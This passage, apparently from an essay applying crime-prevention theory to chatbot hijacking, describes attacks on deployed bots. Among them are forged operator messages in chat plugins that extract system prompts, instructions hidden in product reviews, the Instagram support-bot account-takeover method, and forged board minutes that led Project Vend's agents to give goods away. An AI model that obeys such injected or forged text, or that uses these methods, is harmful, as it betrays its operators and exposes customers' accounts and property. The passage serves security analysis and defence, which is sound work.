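Cohen and Felson's list leaves out some properties that matter a great deal for bots. A bot answers everyone, at any hour, and usually many people at once. It doesn't get tired or fed up, so an operator can leave it alone with the public all night. But it also doesn't become suspicious from one conversation to the next, as a shop assistant would on hearing the same odd request from a fifth customer. A bot typically starts each conversation with the same instructions and no memory of the others, so earlier hijacking attempts don't make it any more guarded. The operator may have logs that show the pattern, but they only help if somebody reads them.

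Attackers can also copy a message that works and reuse it exactly. Bots that share a model and similar instructions are likely to respond in similar ways, so a message that hijacks one will often work on others. A con that fools one shop assistant may fail on the next, because people differ and the con artist has to perform it again.

In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan compare a bot with a drive-through worker, which helps to identify the defences that a bot lacks. They describe three layers of human defence. The first is instinct about what is normal, which makes people especially careful about anything they can't undo. The second is social, as people learn from dealing with others whom to trust, and remember who cheated them. The third is the training employers provide, with procedures, approvals and a manager to consult. People also have what the essay calls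 an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong.

A bot can imitate some of this. Its instructions can include procedures, and its training gives it a fair idea of what customers normally ask for. But it has no history with the person typing and can't see whether someone claiming to be a manager is wearing a uniform. Schneier and Raghavan argue that models also tend to try to please the person asking and to answer when they should admit ignorance.

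People can be manipulated too, as the essay acknowledges. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. But he had to talk to each manager at length, and that makes such a trick slow to spread.

Schneier and Raghavan attribute the overconfidence and eagerness to please to the way developers train models, and the missing reflex to poor engineering, so those could improve without a scientific breakthrough. They are more pessimistic overall, arguing that an AI agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. For a drive-through they would choose fast and secure, with a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. They assert this trade-off without testing it. Their remark that models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader is already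 dated for the best models. The lack of a manager to consult is a longer-lasting problem, because a better model doesn't supply one.

### Weak points in ready-made bots

Many small businesses install a plugin instead of building their own bot. The plugin is a ready-made component that puts a chat window on the site and passes messages to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied 17 of these plugins. They searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive covering 38.3 million registered domains, and found the plugins on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. Many of the sites belonged to online shops and small firms, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports. The researchers left out the more expensive systems that large companies buy, so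 we can learn little from the results about bots like DPD's.

The researchers installed each plugin on their own test site to see how it worked. Eight of the 17 had the same flaw. With every new message, the visitor's browser sent back some or all of the conversation so far, and the plugin didn't check whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor with some technical skill could therefore make up earlier replies from the bot. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages that appeared to come from the operator. Training a model to give the operator priority can't help with this, because the plugin labels the visitor's words as the operator's.

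About 8,000 sites, or three quarters of the sample, used a plugin with this flaw. Only 125 of the 200 sites in the spot check had a working bot. If that share held across the sample, about 5,000 working bots were exposed. The researchers reported the flaw to the plugins' developers, and the maker of the most widely used plugin, which had been on about 4,000 of the affected sites, fixed it. The second most popular plugin, on 2,400 sites, now logs a warning but remains vulnerable.

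Kaya and colleagues also tested the flaw on live bots, trying to get them to reveal their instructions on 300 sites chosen at random from those using the most popular plugin. Simply asking worked on 1 per cent of the bots. Adding a forged message worked on 55 or 56 per cent, depending on whether it appeared to come from the bot or the operator. Together, these attempts recovered instructions from 219 bots. Of those instructions, 76 per cent were minor variations on a standard template, so a message that works on one of these bots has a good chance of working on many others.

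Attackers can also reach a bot through the text it reads. Fifteen of the plugins could collect text from the operator's website so that the bot could answer questions about it, and none of them separated the operator's own text from what strangers had posted there. An attacker could hide instructions in a product review and wait for a customer to ask about the product. The researchers asked working bots at 100 online shops about existing reviews, without planting anything on the sites. Thirteen gave details that could only have come from customers' posts. A route for an attack therefore exists at those shops, though the test doesn't show that anyone has used it.

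Laboratory tests measured how much a forged message helps. Kaya and colleagues simulated a water bottle company's bot on 11 models and tried to make it write a short computer program, repeating each test ten times. When the bot ran on OpenAI's models with loosely worded instructions, a visitor who could pose as the operator succeeded in 49 of 50 tries, compared with none of 50 for a visitor limited to ordinary messages. Even when the instructions prohibited programming, posing as the operator worked in 12 of 50 tries.

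Across all 11 models, ordinary messages to the loosely instructed bot worked in 11 of 110 tries. (The paper's text puts the rate at about 20 per cent, but its detailed results come to 10 per cent.) They worked in all ten tries against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and in one against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing a model from a menu may therefore be the most important security decision a shop owner makes, and the owner may not realize it.

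Forging a conversation takes more preparation than typing a joke, so a bored customer is less likely to exploit this flaw. It matters more for hijackers who write software and for anyone who later downloads that software.

### How a crowd beats a low failure rate

Most operators would be pleased with a bot that resisted 99 per cent of attacks. On a public website, that may not be enough. Suppose each try has a probability p of succeeding. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

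1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches one half after 69 tries, about 63 per cent after 100, and about 99 per cent after 500.

A public bot can be hijacked even if no single visitor is persistent. Suppose a shopper has a 1 per cent chance of talking a bot into a $20 discount. The attempt is worth 20 cents to the shopper, which hardly justifies typing the message. But if the bot has 20,000 conversations a month and one in 200 is a hijacking attempt, it receives 100 attempts a month. At the same odds, an average of one a month will succeed, even if each visitor tries only once. One success may be enough for hijackers who want a funny screenshot.

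In practice the tries aren't independent. Many hijackers use the same few tricks, and a trick that has failed on a bot once will probably fail there again. Kaya and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. Ordinary messages had an average success rate of 10 per cent, so if every try had been independent, repeating a message ten times should have worked at least once on about 65 per cent of the models. It worked on only two of the 11.

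The same thing happens when bots differ in strength. Suppose one bot in ten gives in to 10 per cent of tries and the other nine never give in. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but after 100 tries on each bot, only the weak one will almost certainly have been hijacked, so the share hijacked is 10 per cent rather than 63 per cent. For a given average success rate p, any variation between bots lowers the share hijacked at least once, because the curve (1 − p)^n bends upwards, so the strong bots gain more safety than the weak ones lose.

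Dependence between attempts can also help attackers, because people learn from one another. If somebody posts a phrasing that works one time in five, the next ten people to use it have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success between them, however poor the odds were before. The simple formula therefore understates the danger when attackers share what works, although it overstates the danger when they all repeat the same ineffective trick.

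### Success rates in late 2026

Developers now publish figures for p, and some publish them for several values of n. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. It had collected the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked well across different models. Each attack hid an instruction in material the model would read during a task. The instruction was meant to make the model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within a given number of attempts.

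| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, although an outside company ran the tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

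A more determined attacker succeeds much more often. In a separate test on programming tasks, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its additional detectors for injected instructions, those figures fell to 2.05 per cent and 18 scenarios.

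The attempts in these results were also far from independent. At 9.26 per cent per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine held. With the detectors on, independent attempts would have broken about 39, more than twice the actual number. The results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have had a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. After 200 real attempts, the success rate was only 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a restricted programming environment, none of the 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

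Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The risk of detection protects a public bot less, because an operator who may notice 200 attempts by one visitor may overlook the same number spread across 200 visitors.

All these tests used planted text, but most people who hijack a public bot type to it directly. One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to that situation. It measures whether a model keeps to higher-ranking instructions when lower-ranking ones conflict with them. OpenAI published results for two models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"), GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users get, scored 99.99 per cent on this test and 97.13 per cent on planted text. GPT-6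 Luna, the version for free users, scored 99.79 and 95.80 per cent. The article doesn't give the number of attempts for either test.

Luna's failure rate on conflicting instructions is 21 times Sol's, although their scores are almost the same. That small difference in scores can matter a lot when many people try to hijack a bot. If each test counts as one independent try, 500 tries would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success against Sol and a 65 per cent chance against Luna.

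Many public bots probably run on something older and cheaper than either. Small operators often set up a bot and leave it alone. In the spot check by Kaya and colleagues, two bots had stopped working because OpenAI had retired the model behind them and nobody had chosen a new one. For bots on older models, their laboratory results, on models from 2024 and 2025, are a better guide than the latest scores. Newer publications help little because Anthropic has removed some older models from its comparison. Competitors had tailored many of the attacks to those models, which made the comparison unfair. Attacks that work on old models are already in circulation, which is one reason to expect those models to do badly.

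A cheaper model isn't always easier to hijack. In the programming test, only 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Fable 5.1. Even a perfect score wouldn't prevent hijackings that break no instruction, such as asking a shoe shop's bot for help with algebra. Defences that operators can add around the model also affect how often attempts succeed.

### Is a bot a place?

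The criminologist Majid Yar made the best-known case against applying routine activity theory online in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005). He accepted that much of the theory carries over. Online targets have value and visibility, for example, and even data has a little inertia, because large files take time to copy and space to store. But in a city, he argued, some places are closer together than others and people move between them on fairly regular schedules, so a criminologist can work out where offenders are likely to run into unguarded targets. On the internet, every site is about equally near to every other, sites appear and vanish quickly, and people are online at all hours. Yar concluded that the theory could be of only limited use there.

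In *Being Pursued Online* (2011), Bradford Reyns, Billy Henson and Bonnie Fisher replied that a network can bring offender and target together in place of a physical location, an argument that built on work by Eck and Clarke. The two need not be present at the same time either, because a stalker can send a message at night that the victim reads the next morning. The researchers tested this adapted theory on cyberstalking in a survey of 974 college students and found that measures of exposure, closeness to likely offenders, guardianship and attractiveness as a target all helped to predict who became a victim.

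Yar returned to the question with Rutger Leukfeldt in *Applying Routine Activity Theory to Cybercrime* (2016). They judged that neither theoretical argument nor earlier studies had settled it, and analysed a survey of 9,161 people covering six offences, including hacking, fraud and stalking. Visibility clearly made a difference, access had mixed effects, and value had almost none. Only parts of the theory worked online, then. This result is more modest than Reyns and colleagues', but it still counts against abandoning the theory.

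Both surveys cover human victims, not bots, so a finding that richer people aren't hacked more often doesn't tell us whether hijackers prefer bots that can issue refunds. Predictions that treat a meeting on a network as equivalent to a meeting in a street do fairly well in the surveys, but this doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

Yar's objection about space mostly doesn't apply to a bot with a fixed address. A support chat stays on the same help page for months, strangers come to it, and one company controls it. The theory requires a setting where offenders can find the target and someone can be responsible for what happens, but not physical distance. Ife and colleagues propose the term "cyberplace" for such settings and define it by location, state and function. For a support chat, these might be its web address, the model and instructions it currently runs on, and the job of answering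 customers. The definition is useful because bots with the same function can differ in state, and Kaya and colleagues found large differences in risk between plugins that do much the same job.

Any page may be one click away, but people find pages through habits, searches and links, and far more of them come across an airline's help page than a village florist's. A reply account on social media is less tied to one place. It has a fixed name but answers wherever anyone mentions it, which can be in any conversation on the platform. ChipotlAI Max is an odd case in between, because its users never had to visit Chipotle's page, although their requests all went to the same servers.

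Yar's point about time is harder to answer. Homes stand empty at certain hours, but strangers can use a public bot all day. If it is always available and never supervised, these conditions can't explain when people hijack it. Attempts might still vary with the working hours of any staff who watch the logs, or in the days after somebody posts a successful trick. An operator could check both by comparing the times of hijacking attempts with the times of ordinary conversations.

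## Who could have stopped the attack: guardians, handlers and place managers

Most public bots run with no staff watching, but operators put checks around them that can serve as capable guardians. Handlers and place managers may also be able to step in. In the spring of 2026, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking a support bot for access. The operator had to report the thefts to state authorities, and the thieves published their instructions, so we can follow the attack and see where someone or something could have stopped it.

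### How the Instagram thefts worked

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began testing an AI support assistant in December 2025 and released it widely in March 2026. In its launch announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish". The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings as well as answer questions. Meta was also offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

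Customers who are locked out of their accounts are hard to serve safely. A logged-in customer has already given some proof of identity, but a locked-out one may have lost the password, the phone and the old email address all at once. The assistant had to help these customers without also helping impostors.

*Hackers Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to Instagram Accounts* (Koebler, 2026) described the method from videos and messages that thieves had shared on Telegram, a messaging service. A thief chose an account, often one with a very short name that collectors would pay for, and used a VPN to make their internet connection appear to come from near the owner's home. After starting a password reset, the thief opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. After the thief entered the code, a second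 email let them choose a new password.

The code proved only that the thief could read mail at an address the thief had just supplied. Nothing compared that address with the ones Instagram already had for the account. Meta confirmed this in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. The system should have rejected the unfamiliar address, but it sent a password reset link there.

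Two-factor authentication protected accounts because it requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, which a thief with a new password still lacked. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a blog about computer crime, the thieves said their method failed on these accounts. The blog added that even codes sent by text message, the weakest version Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. According to a correction in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, thieves could trigger password resets on protected accounts but could not take them over.

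One report conflicts with this. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta employee who researches app features, said someone had hacked a secondary account with two-factor authentication switched on. The attacker may have got into that account another way. The people advertising the method admitted that it didn't get past two-factor authentication, which is fairly good evidence because they had every reason to boast if it did.

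### Two months in circulation

A Telegram channel posted about the flaw at the end of March, Koebler reports, less than two weeks after Meta's announcement. The entry for Meta in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach from 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. By then the instructions had spread to several Telegram channels, and intruders had defaced the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House and that of a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta therefore discovered the thefts about two months after the first post, when they were already becoming public. (It disputes that the White House account fell to this particular method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.)

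Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its 'AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) refers to a three-week spree, which is shorter than the period in the Maine filing. The filing is the better source because Meta could consult its own records.

It is less clear when the thefts stopped. Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attack and cancelled every reset link the tool had sent. But users reported losing their accounts on 2 June, and people on Telegram claimed that Meta had removed only a button and that anyone who could write a script could still reach the system behind it. Some of the late reports may have come from people Meta had locked out, since it made affected users prove their identity again, but that wouldn't explain reports of newly stolen accounts.

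The Maine filing lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. In the Nebraska letter, Meta explained that its count of 37 for that state covered users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called this count an upper bound because some of the people who entered the accounts may have been the owners. An owner who had lost an old email address and typed in a new one would have left much the same trace as a thief. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national total.

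According to internal documents cited in Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a New York Times story, roughly 34,000 accounts were affected and 20,000 of them were breached. More than 3,500 accounts also had their user names taken and changed. These accounts are the most certain to have been stolen, because an owner who has just recovered an account has little reason to rename it. The true number of thefts is probably well above 3,500, since an intruder who only wanted to read private messages or post propaganda would have left the name alone.

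### Did the tool work as intended?

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path", meaning another part of the software. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that some internal checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". On this account, the assistant submitted the request correctly, and the other part of the software approved it when it should have refused.

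Critics reply that Meta should never have built the system that way. Willison (2026), who gave prompt injection its name, thought this case hardly qualified, because nobody had to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Meta had connected a support bot to the whole account recovery process, so a single request could lead to a takeover. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. The attacker controls what the model reads, so software outside the model has to verify who is asking and decide whether to allow the action.

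Meta and Stack Overflow both locate the failure outside the model, in a missing identity check, but they disagree about what counts as the tool. Meta is right that the tool did its job if the tool is only the part that chats. But the whole service that Meta offered to people who were locked out didn't work, because its purpose was to return accounts to their owners. Treating the whole service as the tool is more useful for prevention, because the thieves attacked the whole service and reached the broken part by talking to the bot.

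The case still counts as hijacking because the thieves made the bot serve their purpose through what they said to it. It also supports Heaton's warning about bots that act without anyone verifying who is asking.

### The missing controllers

The table follows the attack and names a controller who might have stopped it at each step.

| Step | Possible controller | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves share the method and lists of valuable names | Handler: Telegram, which can close channels | Apparently absent |
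| A thief seems to connect from the owner's city | Place manager: Meta, which runs the recovery page | Present, but a VPN defeated the location check |
| The thief asks to link a new email address | Guardian: a comparison with the addresses on file | Absent because of the bug |
| The assistant sends a code to the new address | Guardian: the code | Present, but it tested the wrong thing |
| The thief logs in with a new password | Guardian: two-factor authentication | Absent unless the owner had switched it on |
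| The thefts continue for six weeks | Place manager: Meta staff looking for unusual resets | Absent until 31 May |

The location check is partly an inference. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) mentions that its systems recognise familiar devices and locations, and the thieves believed they needed a VPN in the right area.

Handlers had few ways to restrain the thieves. A platform can usually suspend an abusive account, but these thieves could ask for another person's account without logging in to one of their own. Telegram could have closed the channels, but their members could have opened new ones.

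Most of the controls in the table belonged to Meta, which managed the place and also built most of the guardians, so one oversight by the company left several gaps at once. In a bar, by contrast, the landlord, a troublemaker's friends and the other customers are different people, so one may notice what another misses. Two-factor authentication, the guardian that worked, differed from the other controls in that the owner had to choose to switch it on.

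A more attentive place manager could have noticed the attack sooner by counting the reset links sent each day to addresses that the accounts had never used. Every theft involved such a link, so the count would have shown the problem even while the number of takeovers was small. The takeovers alone were easy to overlook, because 20,225 over 44 days averages about 460 a day on a service with roughly three billion accounts. The daily number probably varied, since MacRumors (2026) reports that takeovers increased once the method became public.

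Meta's March announcement described a more sophisticated safeguard, an AI system that had prevented a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, which seemed harmless separately but suspicious together. Thieves who renamed the accounts they stole also changed the password and edited the profile, but they disguised their location. Meta was describing early tests, so the system may not have been monitoring these accounts.

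After the thefts, Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to the internal documents, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left all its other AI support products running.

### Present is not the same as capable

Several of the controls in the table were active during the thefts. MacRumors reports that the assistant sometimes also asked for a selfie to prove identity, and that thieves used AI to get past this check. Criminologists allow for such failures by requiring that a guardian be capable, and *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites research by Hollis and colleagues showing that guardianship depends on capability, not presence. The paper itself applies the triangle to AI agents that misbehave, not to people who misuse bots.

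To stop a hijacking, a guardian has to notice it, distinguish it from ordinary use, and have the power to interrupt it before the harm is done. The selfie check could stop a request but couldn't always tell a real face from a fake one. The one-time code could also stop a request, but it checked something irrelevant. People who read the Telegram channels in April could see what was happening but had no control over Instagram's recovery system. They could have warned Meta if they had been willing to and had found someone who would listen.

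A guardian in the street often deters people by being visible. A burglar who sees a neighbour at the window doesn't test whether the neighbour would call the police. Visibility helps a bot's guardians less, because an attacker can try a request with little effort or risk and see what happens. An untested weak check may look capable for months, until someone gets past it and tells others how.

### A fixed check in code

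The missing email comparison is the simplest kind of guardian. Software compares two addresses and rejects the request if they differ. Polite or clever wording can't get a hijacker past this check, because the software doesn't process the conversation. The check also costs almost nothing to run and works at any hour.

The check handles only the cases its programmer foresaw. An owner who has lost access to every old email address fails it, as a thief would. If a thief has already replaced the address on file, a check against the current address alone would favour the thief over the owner. Meta's letter refers to addresses "not previously associated with the account", so the intended check apparently included older addresses too.

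Strict checks can delay an owner's recovery of an account, which partly explains the appeal of a flexible assistant. Krebs on Security quotes another security blog's complaint that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta reported in December 2025 that its improvements had raised the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts by more than 30 per cent in the United States and Canada. That figure predates the assistant's wide release and doesn't measure how many people gained access to accounts that weren't theirs.

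When a fixed check breaks, it also breaks for everyone. The faulty code treated every thief the same way, whereas a tired clerk may miss one impostor and still stop the next. Operators can reduce this risk by testing whether a check rejects invalid requests as well as whether it accepts valid ones. A programmer who had tried to recover a test account with a stranger's email address would have found the bug in minutes.

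### A second model as supervisor

Some attacks are too varied for a fixed check to catch. A customer may give a good reason for a refund or an invented one, and a check that compares two values can't distinguish them. Operators can have a second language model review the first one's decisions, but two trials of an AI shopkeeper show how this can go wrong.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end the discounts, but it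 was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue.

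The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic doubted that the supervisor deserved the credit. It thought procedures had helped more, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Several things changed at once, so the trial can't isolate the effect of any one.

The Wall Street Journal ran a harsher test with the same two companies. Joanna Stern (2025) reported in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* that nearly 70 journalists joined a Slack channel to deal with Claudius. Over more than 140 messages, one persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a period of free goods. When another told it that it had broken a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, Claudius cut its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation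 5 and a live fish, and the business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

Anthropic then supplied a newer model and another agent, Seymour Cash, and prices returned for a while. A journalist responded with a forged document stating that the business existed for the staff's enjoyment, and forged board minutes suspending Seymour's authority. Claudius passed these on to Seymour. The two agents discussed and accepted them, and everything was free again.

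The arithmetic of supervision explains why a second model may add less than it promises. If the bot gives in to an attack with probability p, and the supervisor then approves the request with probability r, the attack succeeds with probability

p × r

Here r has to be the chance that the supervisor approves a request that has already fooled the bot. If both agents run on similar models and read the same forged minutes, a request that fools one will often fool the other. Suppose p is 10 per cent and r is 80 per cent (invented figures). The supervisor then cuts the risk only from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. If r were 10 per cent, the risk would fall to 1 per cent.

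Both trials used models from 2025, and newer ones are harder to fool. The participants were also colleagues whom the companies had invited to test the system, so their success rates are a poor guide to how ordinary customers would do. Seymour's main handicap, however, was its lack of an independent record to consult, more than its intelligence. Its evidence about the board came from the people it was supposed to guard against. A new employee might also have believed the minutes, but could have telephoned a board member.

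A model can do better as a guardian when its job is narrower. The detectors that Anthropic adds to Claude Fable 5.1, which only look for injected instructions and don't also run a shop or serve customers, cut an automated attacker's success rate by more than three quarters. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a supervising model should have one question to answer and, where possible, facts that the attacker didn't supply.

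### Staff who can step in

The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the email address. One victim complained in Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta's AI hand over Instagram accounts* that there was "literally no person anywhere to catch it". Users who had lost accounts told 404 Media, which published Koebler's report, that they couldn't reach a human afterwards either.

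Unlike code or a second model, staff can telephone someone to check a story and, if they have the authority, stop the whole service. But people aren't reliably capable guardians of accounts. The Next Web notes that before this method appeared, thieves who wanted valuable Instagram names would bribe insiders at phone companies to transfer a victim's number. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that human support employees can be manipulated into giving away access, just as bots can. A human would therefore plausibly have stopped most of these thefts, but staff can't be counted on to prevent account theft in general.

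Human review also takes a lot of staff time, so operators have to decide where to use it. If a bot has 20,000 conversations a month and one in 50 leads to something hard to undo, such as a large refund or a new email address, staff would have 400 requests to review. At five minutes each, that takes about 33 hours a month, which a medium-sized company could probably afford. Reading all 20,000 conversations at the same pace would take more than 1,600 hours, or about ten full-time employees.

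This works only if code selects which requests go to staff. If the bot decides, a hijacker who can persuade it to grant a refund can probably also persuade it to skip the review. Staff also need time and a reason to refuse. A reviewer who sees hundreds of honest requests for every dishonest one, and whose manager measures only speed, may approve requests about as freely as Seymour did. If the operator removes the bot's power to make the change, staff have less to review, but customers have to wait for a person.

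### Bystanders

Felson and Clarke's guardians were mostly ordinary people who happened to be nearby. The best evidence that bystanders can protect a machine comes from *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015), a study of a robot that patrolled a shopping centre in Osaka, Japan. The robot politely asked anyone blocking its way to move. Children often refused and kept obstructing it, and some went on to insult, kick or punch it.

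The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely. It included how long people had been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, which let sensors roughly separate adults from children. They combined the model with a simulation of pedestrian movement so the robot could estimate the risk along different routes. When children surrounded the robot and no adult was close, it headed for taller people or a busier area before any abuse began. In a trial in the shopping centre, people abused the robot less when it used this system.

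The robot moved the encounter to a place where a guardian was more likely to be present, without becoming any stronger and without anyone punishing or lecturing the children. This is almost pure situational prevention. Some of the adults were probably handlers too, because a parent has influence over a child that a passing shopper lacks, and the trial doesn't separate the two effects. It also involved only one kind of robot and mostly young children, who have more to fear from a disapproving adult than someone with a laptop does.

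A chatbot can't move towards a nearby parent as the robot could, and a private support chat has no bystanders. The closest equivalent is to pass a conversation to staff when it starts to look risky, before the bot has agreed to anything. An operator could build a risk model from its own logs, as the researchers did from their observations, using signs such as repeated refusals or a sudden change of subject. Like the robot's model, it would only need to be right often enough to justify the interruptions.

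Bots that work in front of a group have bystanders who can step in, but they don't always do so. During the second phase of *Project Vend*, an employee proposed that Claudius agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour both supported the idea until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan. That employee was a capable guardian, who knew something the two agents had overlooked and spoke up in time. Dozens of people in the Wall Street Journal's channel could have challenged the forged minutes in the same way, but they had little reason to object because they were getting free snacks and a good story.

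## How an audience rewards hijacking and spreads it

The journalists in the Wall Street Journal's channel were an audience as well as bystanders, and an audience affects hijacking in two ways. It gives attackers attention, which is the term A in the rule for deciding whether to try. The people watching also learn that the bot can be hijacked, and often the exact words that did it, and some of them become the next attackers. Cornish and Clarke's grid lists the remedies for these effects separately, with denying benefits under reducing rewards and discouraging imitation under reducing provocations.

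The effects also change different terms of the rule. Suppose a funny screenshot is worth $10 to someone, but only if the trick works (the numbers are invented). Thinking up a trick takes $1 worth of effort and has a 5 per cent chance of success. The attempt is worth 0.50 − 1 = −$0.50, so this person leaves the bot alone. Then somebody posts the wording of a trick that works half the time, and copying it takes only 20 cents' worth of effort. The joke is now stale and the screenshot is worth just $5, but the attempt is worth 2.50 − 0.20 = $2.30. The person now tries, despite the smaller reward, because the post raised the chance of success and reduced the effort. A post that showed the result but hid the wording would mainly advertise the attention on offer, without making success much more likely.

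### remoteli.io, September 2022

The Twitter bot that threatened to overthrow the president belonged to remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job listings. The trick used against it was only days old. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), researchers at Preamble, an AI safety startup, had just described the weakness in an academic paper. Riley Goodside then made it much more widely known by posting examples on Twitter. Willison dates those posts to 11 September, while the copy in The Decoder is dated 12 September, a difference that time zones would explain. Willison named the attack on 12 September.

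On Thursday 15 September, a few Twitter users found that the trick worked on remoteli.io's bot. The Decoder reports that people got it to make pictures out of typed characters, accept full responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and call members of the US Congress serial killers. Ars Technica reports that the hijack went viral and hundreds of people tried it. The bot shut down late on the day before the Ars Technica article appeared, so no earlier than Thursday evening, about four days after Goodside's first examples.

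The figure of "hundreds" is a journalist's estimate, and nobody seems to have published a count. It is also unclear who switched the bot off. The operator seems most likely, but Twitter and OpenAI also had reason to, because some of the bot's posts broke Twitter's rules and OpenAI had to approve products built on GPT-3.

This bot replied in public, so a successful hijacker automatically had an audience. The hijacker's message appeared directly above the reply, so anyone who laughed at the result could also see how to get it. The Decoder pointed out that the trick needed no programming and was easy to copy. A reader could change the last few words, send the message and see a personal version of the joke within moments.

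That last step probably kept the wave going. An exact copy of someone else's joke gets little attention, but this trick let each person choose what the bot would say, so later users could reuse an earlier user's discovery and still have something new to show.

### Microsoft's Tay

Six years earlier, Twitter users had also hijacked a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft released Tay, an experimental bot with the manner of a teenage girl, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft meant Tay to learn more about language as more people chatted with it, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

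Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that the company had overlooked this kind of attack. He didn't explain how it worked. PCWorld reports that many people believed users had asked Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary.

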